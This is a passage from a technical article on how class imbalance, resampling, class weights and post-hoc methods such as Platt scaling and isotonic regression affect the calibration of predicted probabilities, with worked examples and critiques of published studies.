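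Firth's method uses a different penalty, which removes most of the small-sample bias from the coefficients but pulls predictions towards one half. Puhr and colleagues show why with a small example. Suppose an event occurs in 5 of 100 people without a risk factor and 1 of 5 people with the risk factor. Maximum likelihood estimates the two risks as 5% and 20%. Here, Firth's method is equivalent to adding half an observation to each of the four cells of the table, which gives 5.5/101, or 5.4%, and 1.5/6, or 25%. The average prediction rises from 5.7% to 6.4% because half of the added observations are events.

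With k predictors, the method adds the equivalent of (k+1)/2 events and as many non-events, so the average prediction is roughly

(events + (k+1)/2) / (n + k + 1).

With 25 events in 500 cases and ten predictors, the average probability predicted by Firth's method is 30.5/511, or 6.0%, while the observed rate is 5%. This 19% excess agrees with the largest that Puhr and colleagues found. With 1,000 events in 100,000 cases, the same ten predictors would raise the average by about 0.5% in relative terms. Allison suggests in his post that there might be a case for always using penalized likelihood, whatever the sample size, and asks for counter-arguments. This excess is one for anyone who wants probabilities and has few events. It can be removed simply by keeping Firth's coefficients and refitting only the intercept, so that the predictions add up to the number of events again. In the simulations,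 this also made the individual probabilities more accurate.

King and Zeng's preferred estimator starts from corrected coefficients like Firth's and moves each small probability further towards one half, to allow for uncertainty in the coefficients. They reported that it had the lowest root mean squared error. Puhr and colleagues found that its overestimate was twice that of Firth's method, reaching 39%, and that it did worst in almost every scenario. They conclude that the ranking of the methods depends on the setting. The number of predictors probably explains much of the disagreement, because the pull towards one half grows with the number of coefficients. King and Zeng's main simulations had one predictor, while those of Puhr and colleagues had ten.

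### Models that fit the training data perfectly

A neural network often has enough parameters to classify every training case correctly, and then log loss has no minimum. If a training case has a logit of 3 in favour of the correct class, its probability is 95% and its loss is 0.049. Doubling all the weights in the last layer raises the logit to 6 and the probability to 99.8%, and cuts the loss to 0.002. The same holds for every correctly classified case, so continued training keeps pushing the logits up. But if only 90% of new cases with a logit of 3 belong to the predicted class, doubling their logits makes their probabilities less accurate and raises their average loss from 0.35 to 0.60, even though training loss falls.

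This happens with balanced classes too. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains why the rare class is affected more. The paper studies a linear classifier with a number of features comparable to the number of training cases, which is a fair description of the last layer of many networks. The points in each class are normally distributed, and the classifier maximizes the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training case. Gradient descent on log loss tends towards this boundary when the classes are separable.

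For new cases, the scores within each class follow a normal curve, and the tails of the two curves overlap. For training cases, there is no overlap. If m is the distance a case would have had on the correct side of the boundary as a new case, and κ is the margin, then as a training case it has

max(κ, m).

With so many features, the classifier can use accidental details of each hard training case to move it to the margin. The two classes share a limit on the total movement, and moving a large fraction of the minority uses little of it because the minority has few cases. The best solution therefore leaves the minority's curve closer to the boundary and moves a larger fraction of its cases. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 features and a 15% minority, more than half of the minority's curve lay short of the margin. New minority cases don't share those accidental details, so many land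 on the wrong side of the boundary.

Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in features taken from real images, film reviews and gene-expression data, including 6,377 reviews with 768 features and a 2% minority class. When they simulated 100 cases with 200 features, the error rate on the minority class approached 100% as that class became rarer, while the error rate on the majority class fell towards zero. If the logits are also too large, a detector of this kind will assign a high probability of "no event" to many real events.

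Their evidence on calibration is weaker. They report that predicted probabilities become more inflated as the minority class gets rarer, but in that simulation they shifted the classifiers' boundaries so that both classes had the same error rate. After that shift, a score of zero gives a predicted probability of 50%, whereas the true probability at that score is the base rate. The inflation would therefore appear even without overfitting.

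### A test set with a different class mix

Most evidence on neural networks comes from image benchmarks with long-tailed training data. Researchers take a balanced collection such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and discard training images until the most common class has, say, 100 times as many as the rarest, but leave the test set balanced. At this ratio, the most common class supplies about 40% of the training images and the rarest 0.4%, while each supplies 10% of the test images. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) states the usual assumption that the images within each class are alike in both sets, which makes the difference between the sets a prior shift.

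A model that was perfectly calibrated on the training mix would appear overconfident on a balanced test set. Suppose an image can only belong to the most common class or the rarest, and the most common class has 100 times as many training images. If the model gives the most common class 90%, which is right for the training mix, the odds are 9 to 1. Balancing the test set divides those odds by 100, to 0.09 to 1, so the prediction is right only about 8% of the time.

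Xu, Chai and Yuan (2021), in *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective*, correct for the mismatch during training. For a class with training share π among C classes, they add log π + log C to its logit while the network trains and leave the term out at test time. The added term absorbs the training mix, and the remaining logits are then suited to equal classes. The ECEs on the balanced test sets were:

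| Training set | Ratio of commonest to rarest class | Ordinary log loss | With the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20.5% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 22.9% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 38.2% | 24.3% |

At the 100-to-1 ratio on CIFAR-10, the offset raised accuracy from 70% to 79%. The offset also changes what the network learns, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate prior shift from overfitting. But prior shift clearly accounts for a good part of the error, and a large part remains. Sarkar likewise found that, at a 30-to-1 training ratio, offsets based on class frequency raised accuracy on a balanced test set, whereas changing the curvature of the loss left it near 16%, the same as ordinary log loss.

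Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, use the same kind of test but adjust the network after training. They fit a temperature, a single number that divides all the logits, on long-tailed validation data. Before adjustment, the network was more overconfident on the balanced test set than on the long-tailed validation set, which is direct evidence that the mismatch in class mix contributes to overconfidence. On CIFAR-10 at the 100-to-1 ratio, the ECE was 21.8% without adjustment, 12.2% with ordinary temperature scaling and 9.8% with their version. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the figures were 10.2%, 6.7% and 3.5%.

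Their version gives more weight to some validation images from rare classes when it fits the temperature. To find the weights, they model each class as a normal distribution of network features and shift a rare class's estimates slightly towards those of similar common classes. The justification assumes that the probability of each class given the image is the same in training and testing, and that only the mix of images differs. This is false under prior shift, as the drop from 90% to 8% shows. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) makes a similar objection, although it describes the training set as the balanced one.

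The weights don't correct for prior shift either. To do that, each image from the rarest class should count 100 times as much as one from the most common class. Chen and Su give every image from a common class a weight of 1, cap the others at 5, and find that most weights are close to 1. No temperature could correct the example above, because dividing the logits by a positive number can lower the 90% towards 50% but never below it, and the correct probability is 8%. The method lowers ECE because it lowers confidence overall, which brings average confidence closer to average accuracy.

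Fraud and disease detectors are usually used on imbalanced data, whereas long-tailed benchmarks have balanced test sets. If 1% of cases are positive in both training and use, there is no mismatch, and a low probability for most cases is correct. The general form of Xu and colleagues' offset is the log of a class's share in training minus the log of its share in use, which is zero here. (They print a plus sign, but then the offset would not be zero when the shares match.) Applying the version for balanced test sets to this detector would multiply every case's odds of being positive by 99 and turn a correct 2% into 67%. The size of the calibration error on a long-tailed benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how badly a deployed detector will be calibrated. However, the network's tendency to fit rare training images by their accidental details also applies to detectors.

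Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, found that the gap between confidence and accuracy was largest among the least confident predictions when training data were balanced, but among moderately confident predictions when the data were long-tailed. They attribute the difference to medium-frequency classes. A single temperature for all predictions can't fit both patterns.

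### Pretrained tabular networks

The same confusion arises with TabPFN, a newer kind of model that is pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled rows, called the context, and a new row, it returns class probabilities for the new row without further training. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested version 2.5 on 11 two-class datasets with contexts of 100 to 1,000 rows. The model was well calibrated with balanced contexts. As the minority's share of the context fell towards 5%, its probabilities shifted further towards the majority, and McDowell and colleagues describe the model as biased.

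Their test set always had 500 cases of each class, however. Suppose 5% of the cases in the context are positive and the model correctly gives a case a 20% chance of being positive for that mix. On a balanced test set, the odds for that case rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, which is a probability of 83%. A model that was correct for its context would therefore look strongly biased towards the majority class.

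McDowell and colleagues' results on cutoffs fit this reading. With two classes, the rule of Collell and colleagues is equivalent to a cutoff at the minority's share of the training data, which here is the context. If the model is calibrated for its context, that cutoff should give the best average accuracy over the two classes, and McDowell and colleagues found the best cutoff roughly there. Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to the minority's share raised this average from 71% to 79%, and accuracy on the worse class from 45% to 73%. A cutoff tests the probabilities at only one point, so the result doesn't prove that the model is calibrated elsewhere.

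Models still perform worse when they have few positive examples. On one dataset with a context of 25 rows, AUROC was clearly lower when only two or three rows (10%) were positive than when half were. AUROC does not depend on the class mix of the test set, so prior shift can't explain the drop.

*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) reports that TabPFN ranked best on log loss and ECE among the classifiers compared on features from image and text networks. The labeled examples given to TabPFN as context were evenly split across classes, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated it is on rare events. A direct test would give TabPFN a context with 5% positives and check its calibration on new cases that are also 5% positive.

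## What do resampling and class weights do to predicted probabilities?

Many developers respond to a rare class by rebalancing the training data, usually until positives and negatives are equally common. They drop negatives (undersampling), repeat positives (random oversampling), create synthetic positives (SMOTE) or give errors on positives more weight (class weighting). Each method makes the event look more common than it is, so the trained model tends to overestimate the event's probability. Bayes' rule gives the size of the overestimate.

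### The shift in the odds

Take a group of cases that share the same features and have a probability p of being positive. If the developer keeps every positive and a random fraction β of the negatives, then for each original case p positives and β(1−p) negatives remain. The probability of the event in what is left of the group is

p_s = p / (p + β(1−p)).

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive this formula. It is simpler in odds:

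p_s/(1−p_s) = (1/β) × p/(1−p).

Undersampling that keeps a fraction β of the negatives multiplies every case's odds by 1/β. At a base rate of 1% there are 99 negatives for each positive, so balancing the classes requires β = 1/99 and multiplies the odds by 99. At a base rate of 10% the factor is 9.

| True probability | After balancing, base rate 10% | After balancing, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
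| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 2% | 16% | 67% |
| 8.3% | 45% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

The cases stay in the same order, so the error doesn't show up in AUROC. The derivation assumes that negatives are dropped at random. Some methods instead delete cases whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to the other class, and then the factor differs from case to case.

Oversampling has the same effect. If each positive appears k times, the group contains kp positives for every 1−p negatives, and its odds rise by a factor of k. Class weighting leaves the data alone but changes which prediction is best. If errors on positives count w times as much, a case with true probability q has an expected log loss of

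−[ w q log p + (1−q) log(1−p) ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives wq/p = (1−q)/(1−p), or

p/(1−p) = w × q/(1−q).

The common "balanced" setting weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency, so at a 1% base rate w is 99 and the odds again rise 99-fold. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) shows that inverting the relation recovers the true probability for differentiable, strictly proper losses in general.

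On the logit scale, the shift adds the same constant, log(1/β), to every case, so a logistic regression can absorb it by changing only its intercept. For example, *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) reports that weighting altered the intercept and raised the rare-class probabilities in a model of chemical compounds. These results describe the prediction that minimizes the expected loss, which a model fitted to finite data may not reach. Decision trees are an exception, discussed below.

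### SMOTE also changes the rare class

SMOTE takes a positive case x_i, picks one of its nearest positive neighbours x_j (usually from the closest five), and places a new positive at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

The extra positives shift the odds as ordinary oversampling does, but they also have a different distribution from real positives. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of SMOTE and its variants, explains this difference from recent theory. A point between two others tends to lie closer to the middle of the class. If x_i and x_j were independent draws, the new point would have only two thirds of the class's variance, because (1−λ)² + λ² averages 2/3. Neighbours are closer together than independent draws, so the real shrinkage is usually smaller. It is larger when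 there are few positives and many features, because then even the nearest neighbours are far apart.

A model trained on these synthetic points underestimates how much positives vary. Suppose the positives follow a normal distribution on one feature, and nearly all the training positives are synthetic, with two thirds of the true variance. Apart from the shift caused by balancing, the odds would be 1.22 times too high at the centre of the class and less than half their correct value two standard deviations away, so multiplying the odds by a constant could not correct both errors.

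### Evidence from logistic regression

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested logistic regression on 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary, which was malignant in 20% of them. The models predicted malignancy from age, the tumour's largest diameter and its number of papillary structures (small outgrowths). The training data had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so balancing should multiply the predicted odds of malignancy by 4.2, giving a calibration intercept of −log 4.2, or −1.44. The intercepts on the 674 women in the test set were −1.32 to −1.50 after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, and 0.05 and 0.06 without rebalancing. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for all the models.

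After a shift of this size, a true risk of 10% appears as 32%. If doctors use the balanced models to refer women with a risk above 30% to a specialist centre, they will also refer women whose true risk is only 9%. At thresholds of 30% and above, these models had a negative net benefit, which means that referring nobody would have been better. Net benefit is the number of cancers found minus the number of false alarms, with the false alarms weighted by the odds at the threshold.

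The researchers also simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,000 training sets in each and between 3 and 24 predictors. At event rates of 30%, 10% and 1%, the log of the ratio of negatives to positives is 0.85, 2.20 and 4.60. The median calibration intercepts after rebalancing were at or below −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5, while those of the uncorrected models stayed between −0.05 and 0.03. Rebalancing did not raise the median AUROC in any scenario. Undersampling often lowered it, with the largest drops when there were few events and many predictors. With 2,500 cases, a 1% event rate and 24 predictors, undersampling left about 25 positives and 25 negatives, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge.

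### Evidence from other models

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the test to six algorithms in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They tested each algorithm with no correction, undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE, or SMOTE followed by deleting cases whose labels differ from their neighbours'. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 18 scenarios, which had event rates of 50%, 20% or 2%. When the event was the minority, nearly every rebalanced model overestimated risk. The exception was a random forest trained on oversampled data, which often stayed well calibrated.

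Two of the algorithms, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, undersample internally. At a 20% event rate, their median calibration intercepts were about −1.3 even without a separate correction, close to the −1.39 expected from balancing the classes. At a 2% event rate, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.02 without correction, 0.19 after undersampling, 0.16 after oversampling and 0.15 after SMOTE. Predicting zero for everyone would also have scored 0.02. With roughly 36 events in 1,797 training cases at this event rate, the uncorrected models' calibration curves varied widely from one dataset to the next.

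Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated each model by adjusting its intercept. This removed the average overestimate, but the rebalanced models seldom became better calibrated than the uncorrected ones. Changing the intercept shifts every logit by the same amount, so it can't fix predictions that are too spread out or too close together. They trained models on 976 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III and tested them on 33,122 others. Every rebalanced model overestimated the risk of death, including the random forest with oversampling.

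Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, also found very poor calibration after resampling, in two simulations and in data from the International Stroke Trial. They tested logistic regression and tree-based models. A formula that undoes the shift generally gave better calibration and the same AUROC, which suggests that the changed base rate caused most of the miscalibration in their tests.

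*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence from real patients. Models were retrained on ten clinical datasets, with 605,842 patients and outcomes that affected 1.9% to 34.9% of cases. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE raised the Brier score by a median of 0.029 to 0.080 and lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01. The results on one dataset match the theory almost exactly. A gradient boosting model predicted survival from sepsis using only age, sex and the number of earlier episodes. Because 92.6% of patients survived, balancing should make the model underestimate survival, and correcting this should take a calibration intercept of log(92.6/7.4), or +2.53. The intercepts for the three methods were 2.53, 2.54 and 2.54, and the Brier score rose from 0.067 to about 0.225.

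Another of their comparisons is unreliable. The logistic regression for cardiovascular death, supposedly trained on the original data, had an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201. Predicting the base rate of about 3% for everyone would score about 0.03. One would expect these figures from a model that already used class weights or balanced data. SMOTE seems to improve the Brier score to 0.176, but the comparison probably includes no model trained on the natural class mix. Such an error would make resampling look less harmful on average than it is.

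### A closer look at tree ensembles

Liu (2026) reaches a milder conclusion about SMOTE and class weights in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting models on five public datasets, with five-fold cross-validation repeated over ten random seeds. The table gives the ECE averaged over both kinds of model.

| Dataset | Positives | No correction | Class weights | Over-sampling | SMOTE | Under-sampling | SMOTE + Platt scaling |
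|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pima | 34.9% | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.039 |
| credit-g | 30.0% | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.026 |
| phoneme | 29.3% | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.079 | 0.011 |
| adult | 23.9% | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.023 |
| yeast_ml8 | 1.4% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.395 | 0.004 |
| Mean | | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.186 | 0.021 |

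Only yeast_ml8 has a rare event, with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, so the averages are weak evidence about rare-event detection. On that dataset, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of the increase to lost data, because undersampling leaves only about 50 training cases. To test this, Liu trained the same random forest on a random subsample of that size and found an ECE of 0.397.

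But that subsample was also balanced, and undersampling also draws a balanced random subsample, so the two results would agree whichever explanation was right. A proper control would be 50 cases with the natural class mix, but that is hardly possible here because such a sample would usually contain one positive or none.

The ECE could not have been this high without the changed class mix. As explained earlier, the ECE can't exceed the base rate plus the average prediction, so an ECE of 0.395 at a 1.4% base rate requires an average prediction of at least 38%. A model trained on a small sample with the natural mix would predict about 1 or 2% on average, so its ECE could hardly exceed 0.04. Losing data probably made individual predictions erratic, but it can't explain an average that high.

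Class weights have little effect for a different reason. Liu's forests grow each tree until every leaf contains only one class, so a leaf of positives gives a probability of 1 whether each positive counts once or 70 times. The weights can change where the tree splits, but not the values in its leaves. The forest's prediction is the share of trees in which a case lands in a positive leaf. Repeating positives also has little effect, because the copies end up in the same leaf. Undersampling has a larger effect because it removes negatives that surrounded the positives, so the positive leaves cover more of the feature space.

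Liu's boosting models don't grow pure leaves, but 200 rounds of boosting can fit a small dataset almost perfectly, which also leaves little for weights to change. Class weights raised the ECE most on the two largest datasets, adult and phoneme, which fits this explanation. Results from Andersen and colleagues fit it too. On 3.7 million blood-glucose measurements from intensive care, oversampling barely changed a random forest's Brier score (0.016 to 0.017), while undersampling raised it to 0.118. The sepsis model, with three features and over 100,000 admissions, could not isolate individual cases, and oversampling shifted its predicted probabilities by the full amount.

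Liu recommends class weighting to developers who want calibrated probabilities. This advice is reasonable only for models that nearly memorize their training data. A logistic regression with balanced weights would overestimate risk about as much as one trained on oversampled data.

The low ECE of SMOTE with Platt scaling should be read with similar caution. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve from scores to outcomes on held-out data, here 30% of each training set. Liu compares SMOTE plus Platt scaling with an uncorrected model that had no Platt scaling. The boosting models were poorly calibrated even before resampling, with an ECE of 0.082 against 0.023 for the forests, so Platt scaling might have helped the uncorrected models just as much. AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.867 with SMOTE and fell back to 0.848 after Platt scaling, partly because the model had less data to train on. The study shows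 that recalibration can correct the probabilities of a model trained with SMOTE, but it doesn't show that using SMOTE first is worthwhile.

### When resampling helps

Undersampling saves computing time but makes estimates less precise, by an amount that depends on how many negatives remain. In the blood-glucose data, 1.85% of the measurements were low, about 68,000 positives, so balancing the classes would cut 3.7 million rows to about 135,000. The variance of the difference between the two classes' averages on a feature is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Compared with keeping all the negatives, keeping one per positive nearly doubles this variance, while keeping ten raises it by only 8% and still removes four fifths of the rows. A developer who needs a smaller dataset therefore has little reason to balance the classes fully, unless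 computing is very expensive.

Resampling can also improve how some models rank cases, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain. Suppose a model estimates two nearby probabilities, each with some random error. Undersampling widens the gap between them when they are small and narrows it when they are large. If the base rate is 1% and undersampling balances the classes, the gap between two cases near 1% grows about 25-fold, while gaps shrink above a true probability of about 9%. The smaller training set makes the errors larger, so undersampling improves the ranking of the two cases only if it widens the gap by a larger factor than it raises the standard deviation of the errors.

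They tested this condition on simulated data with 5% positives and training sets of 1,000 cases. It held for 89% of the test points, and among these the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75 after balancing. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities or the size of the errors, so nobody can use the condition to tell in advance whether undersampling will help. It also assumes that the errors are equally large at every probability. In logistic regression the errors arise on the logit scale, where undersampling adds the same constant to every case and leaves the gaps between cases unchanged. This may be why resampling did not improve AUROC for logistic regression.

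Random forests are more likely to benefit from balancing. A forest of 100 fully grown trees gives probabilities in steps of 1%, so it can barely distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. At the class ratio in the blood-glucose data, balancing would turn these into 5% and 21%. In those data, undersampling raised the forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, the only clear gain that Andersen and colleagues found. However, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends mostly on how many of the highest-scoring cases are real events, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Both changes would be expected if undersampling spread out the low risks and squeezed the high ones together. The loss matters more when people can investigate only the top alarms.

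Carriero and colleagues also found higher AUROC for random forests and support vector machines (classifiers that maximize the margin between the classes) at a 2% event rate. With XGBoost, a widely used version of gradient boosting, every correction worsened the ranking. After recalibration, undersampling slightly improved both ranking and calibration for support vector machines and forests in some scenarios.

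Resampling seems to help less as models get stronger. Intharah and colleagues report that Kovács's 2019 benchmark of 85 oversampling methods found that SMOTE raised the average AUROC of a single decision tree from 0.81 to 0.88 over 104 datasets. The benchmark included no strong ensembles. In their own test on 106 datasets, Intharah and colleagues found no difference in AUROC between SMOTE and no resampling for random forests or gradient boosting. They also found that SMOTE lowered the AUROC of TabPFN-3.5, a later version of the pretrained network described in the previous section, by a median of 0.017 and raised its Brier score by 0.012.

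### Moving the cutoff instead

People probably resample most often because their classifier uses a fixed cutoff of 0.5. At a 1% event rate, the uncorrected models in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* had a median detection rate of 0% at that cutoff. Resampling or class weights may be the easiest way to get any alarms in software that accepts only class labels or always applies 0.5.

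A developer who can change the cutoff can get the same alarms as rebalancing without retraining. A balanced model gives a probability of 50% to cases whose true probability equals the base rate, so a cutoff of 0.5 on a well-fitted balanced model matches a cutoff at the base rate on the original model. In the ovarian tumour data, the uncorrected models found 29 to 31% of the cancers at a cutoff of 0.5. Lowering the cutoff to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, or rebalancing and keeping 0.5, found 69 to 75% of the cancers and correctly cleared 74 to 78% of the benign tumours.

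Rebalancing also implicitly sets the relative cost of errors. At a base rate of 1%, a balanced model with a cutoff of 0.5 flags every case with a true probability above 1%. By the cost rule F/(F+M), that is right only if a missed event costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. The bank from the first section should check only payments with a fraud probability above 2%. For a payment with a 1.5% risk, which the balanced model would flag, checking costs $19.70 on average and letting it through costs $14.70. The bank could keep the balanced model and raise its cutoff to 67%, but it would have to know that rebalancing had shifted the probabilities.

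Much of the research on SMOTE can't show whether it produces a better model or just has the effect of a lower cutoff. Of the 71 empirical studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, 41 report the G-mean, the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of negatives correctly classified. Balancing the training data moves a classifier close to the cutoff that maximizes the G-mean. In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, which paired the 106 datasets with six kinds of model, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of the pairs on G-mean but in only 49.7% on AUROC, and it worsened the Brier score in 74%. For random forests and gradient boosting, choosing the cutoff on the training data gave a median G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did. Only three of the 71 studies compared their method with moving the cutoff, and only one compared it with plain class weights.

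None of the 71 studies reports a measure of calibration. Calibration checks are also rare outside this literature. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to practical problems and read 110 of them in full. Two of the 110 assessed calibration. In 46, the researchers had resampled the test data too, so a calibration check on those data would have used the wrong base rate. In nearly half of the applications in the wider sample, the model was meant to inform a decision about a person, such as a patient or a borrower.

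## How can probabilities be corrected after training?

When a developer has undersampled the negatives, simple arithmetic can reverse the effect on the probabilities. Keeping a fraction β of the negatives multiplies every case's odds by 1/β, so multiplying the odds by β restores them. If s is the model's output, the corrected probability is

p = βs / (βs − s + 1).

If a probability is correct in a population with base rate b, multiplying its odds by [b′/(1−b′)] / [b/(1−b)] makes it correct after a prior shift to base rate b′. Elkan proved this theorem in 2001, and Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) worked out the special case for undersampling in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*.

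Suppose a bank has 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and trains a model on all the frauds and one in 99 of the legitimate payments. Then β is 1/99, and a payment with an output of 0.90 has a corrected probability of

0.0091 / (0.0091 − 0.90 + 1) = 8.3%.

Counting payments gives the same answer. If the model is calibrated on its training data, 90 of every 100 training payments with an output of 0.90 are fraudulent and 10 are legitimate. Those 10 represent 990 payments in the full data, so 90 of 1,080 are fraudulent.

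The formula is exact if the developer dropped negatives at random, the base rate in use matches the original data, and the model's output is the true probability for the undersampled data. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Elkan stressed that the theorem concerns true probabilities, whereas a trained model only estimates them. The formula can't fully correct a model trained with SMOTE, which also changes what the positives look like. If the base rate has drifted, the developer needs to estimate it again.

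### Why the exact correction fails for random forests

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, tested the formula on human-caused wildfires around Lac La Biche in Alberta. Each case was a 10-kilometre square on one day, and 0.06% of the training cases had a fire. They kept 1%, 4%, 7% or 10% of the negatives, trained forests of 500 fully grown trees, and corrected the outputs. They also varied how many of the 15 predictors each split in a tree could choose from. The corrected probabilities add up to the expected number of fires in the test years, which neither setting should change, but the largest total was more than 40% above the smallest. In a simulation with a base rate of 2.1%, the average estimates differed by nearly 20% between settings, and almost all were too high.

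To find the cause, they compared two forests in a simulation that kept 3% of the negatives. One forest chose from two random predictors at each split, and the other chose from all ten.

| | Two predictors per split | Ten predictors per split | Ratio, ten to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output before correction | 0.952 | 0.984 | 1.03 |
| Highest probability after correction | 0.373 | 0.649 | 1.74 |
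| Lowest output before correction | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.40 |
| Lowest probability after correction | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.39 |

The explanation has three steps:

1. When every split can use all ten predictors, the trees resemble one another more. A forest averages its trees, so its outputs are slightly more extreme when the trees agree.
2. Before correction this hardly matters, and the two forests had virtually the same average output.
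3. The formula multiplies small outputs by about 0.03 but leaves outputs close to 1 almost unchanged. A small difference between two high outputs therefore becomes a large one, and the average corrected probability was 4.9% higher for the forest with ten predictors.

The formula multiplies a small error in the output s by its slope, β/(1 − (1−β)s)². With β at 0.03, the slope is 0.03 for outputs near 0, reaches 1 at an output of about 0.85, and rises to 33 near 1. Spreading the outputs out also raises the average corrected probability, even when the average output stays the same. Two cases with outputs of 0.90 each get a corrected probability of 21%, but outputs of 0.85 and 0.95 get 15% and 36%, which average 25%. The formula is therefore least reliable for the highest scores, which matter most in a detector.

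It is less clear why the share of negatives kept has an effect. Phelps and colleagues found that single, fully grown trees overestimated the average risk in imbalanced data, by 4% when about 30% of cases were positive and by 23% when 2% were. Keeping 10% of the wildfire negatives instead of 1% cuts the positives from about 6% of the training data to 0.6%, so the overestimate could grow, and the formula does not correct it. With normally distributed predictors, however, the overestimate never exceeded 4%. With 11 predictors in the wildfire model instead of 15, keeping more negatives seemed to lower the predicted number of fires. Only the effect of the number of predictors per split appeared in every version of the wildfire test.

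The formula also needs adjusting for a balanced random forest, which draws a new balanced sample for every tree. Because it draws positives with replacement, each tree gets only about 63% of them, whereas the formula treats all of them as kept. Repeated draws restore the number of positives but, as with oversampling, add little in a fully grown tree. By this argument, the formula would make the odds about 37% too low. Phelps and colleagues derived the 63% from the sampling probabilities and did not test the correction on data.

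### Fitting a correction to held-out data

A developer who can't trust a model's outputs can learn a correction from labelled cases that the model has not trained on. The developer runs the model on these cases, fits a map from its outputs to the actual outcomes, and applies the map to every new case. Because the held-out cases have the natural class mix, the map can correct for both undersampling and the model's own errors.

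The common maps differ mainly in how many numbers the developer must estimate. Below, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a logit back into a probability.

| Map | Corrected probability | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(s) / T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling on the output | σ(a·s + c) | 2 |
| Platt scaling on the logit | σ(a·logit(s) + c) | 2 |
| Beta calibration | σ(a·log s − b·log(1−s) + c) | 3 |
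| Isotonic regression | a non-decreasing step function | one per step |

For the first four methods, the developer chooses the parameters that minimize log loss on the held-out cases. Temperature scaling can't correct for undersampling or prior shift because it leaves an output of 0.5 unchanged, whereas in the bank's model 0.5 should become 1%. Platt scaling on the logit can correct for undersampling exactly, with a = 1 and c = log β. Beta calibration includes Platt scaling on the logit as the case a = b. For small outputs log(1−s) is close to zero, so a controls the shape of the map among low scores, while b controls it among high ones.

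Platt scaling was designed for support vector machines, whose scores can be any real number, so it also suits other scores that are not probabilities. For example, in *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores*, Kim and Park (2026) add a second score to a classifier's standardized output to improve its ranking of rare cases. They train the classifier on the natural class mix, then fit a Platt curve to the combined score on held-out data with the same mix.

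Isotonic regression makes only one assumption about the shape of the map, which is that a higher output never means a lower probability. As *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) notes, it also needs no tuning. The usual algorithm sorts the held-out cases by output and starts with each outcome as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher average than the next one, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until the averages never fall. Suppose seven cases, sorted from lowest output to highest, have the outcomes

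0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

The third case is positive and the fourth negative, so they merge into a block with an average of 1/2. This average is above the fifth outcome, which is 0, so all three merge into a block with an average of 1/3. The fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1.

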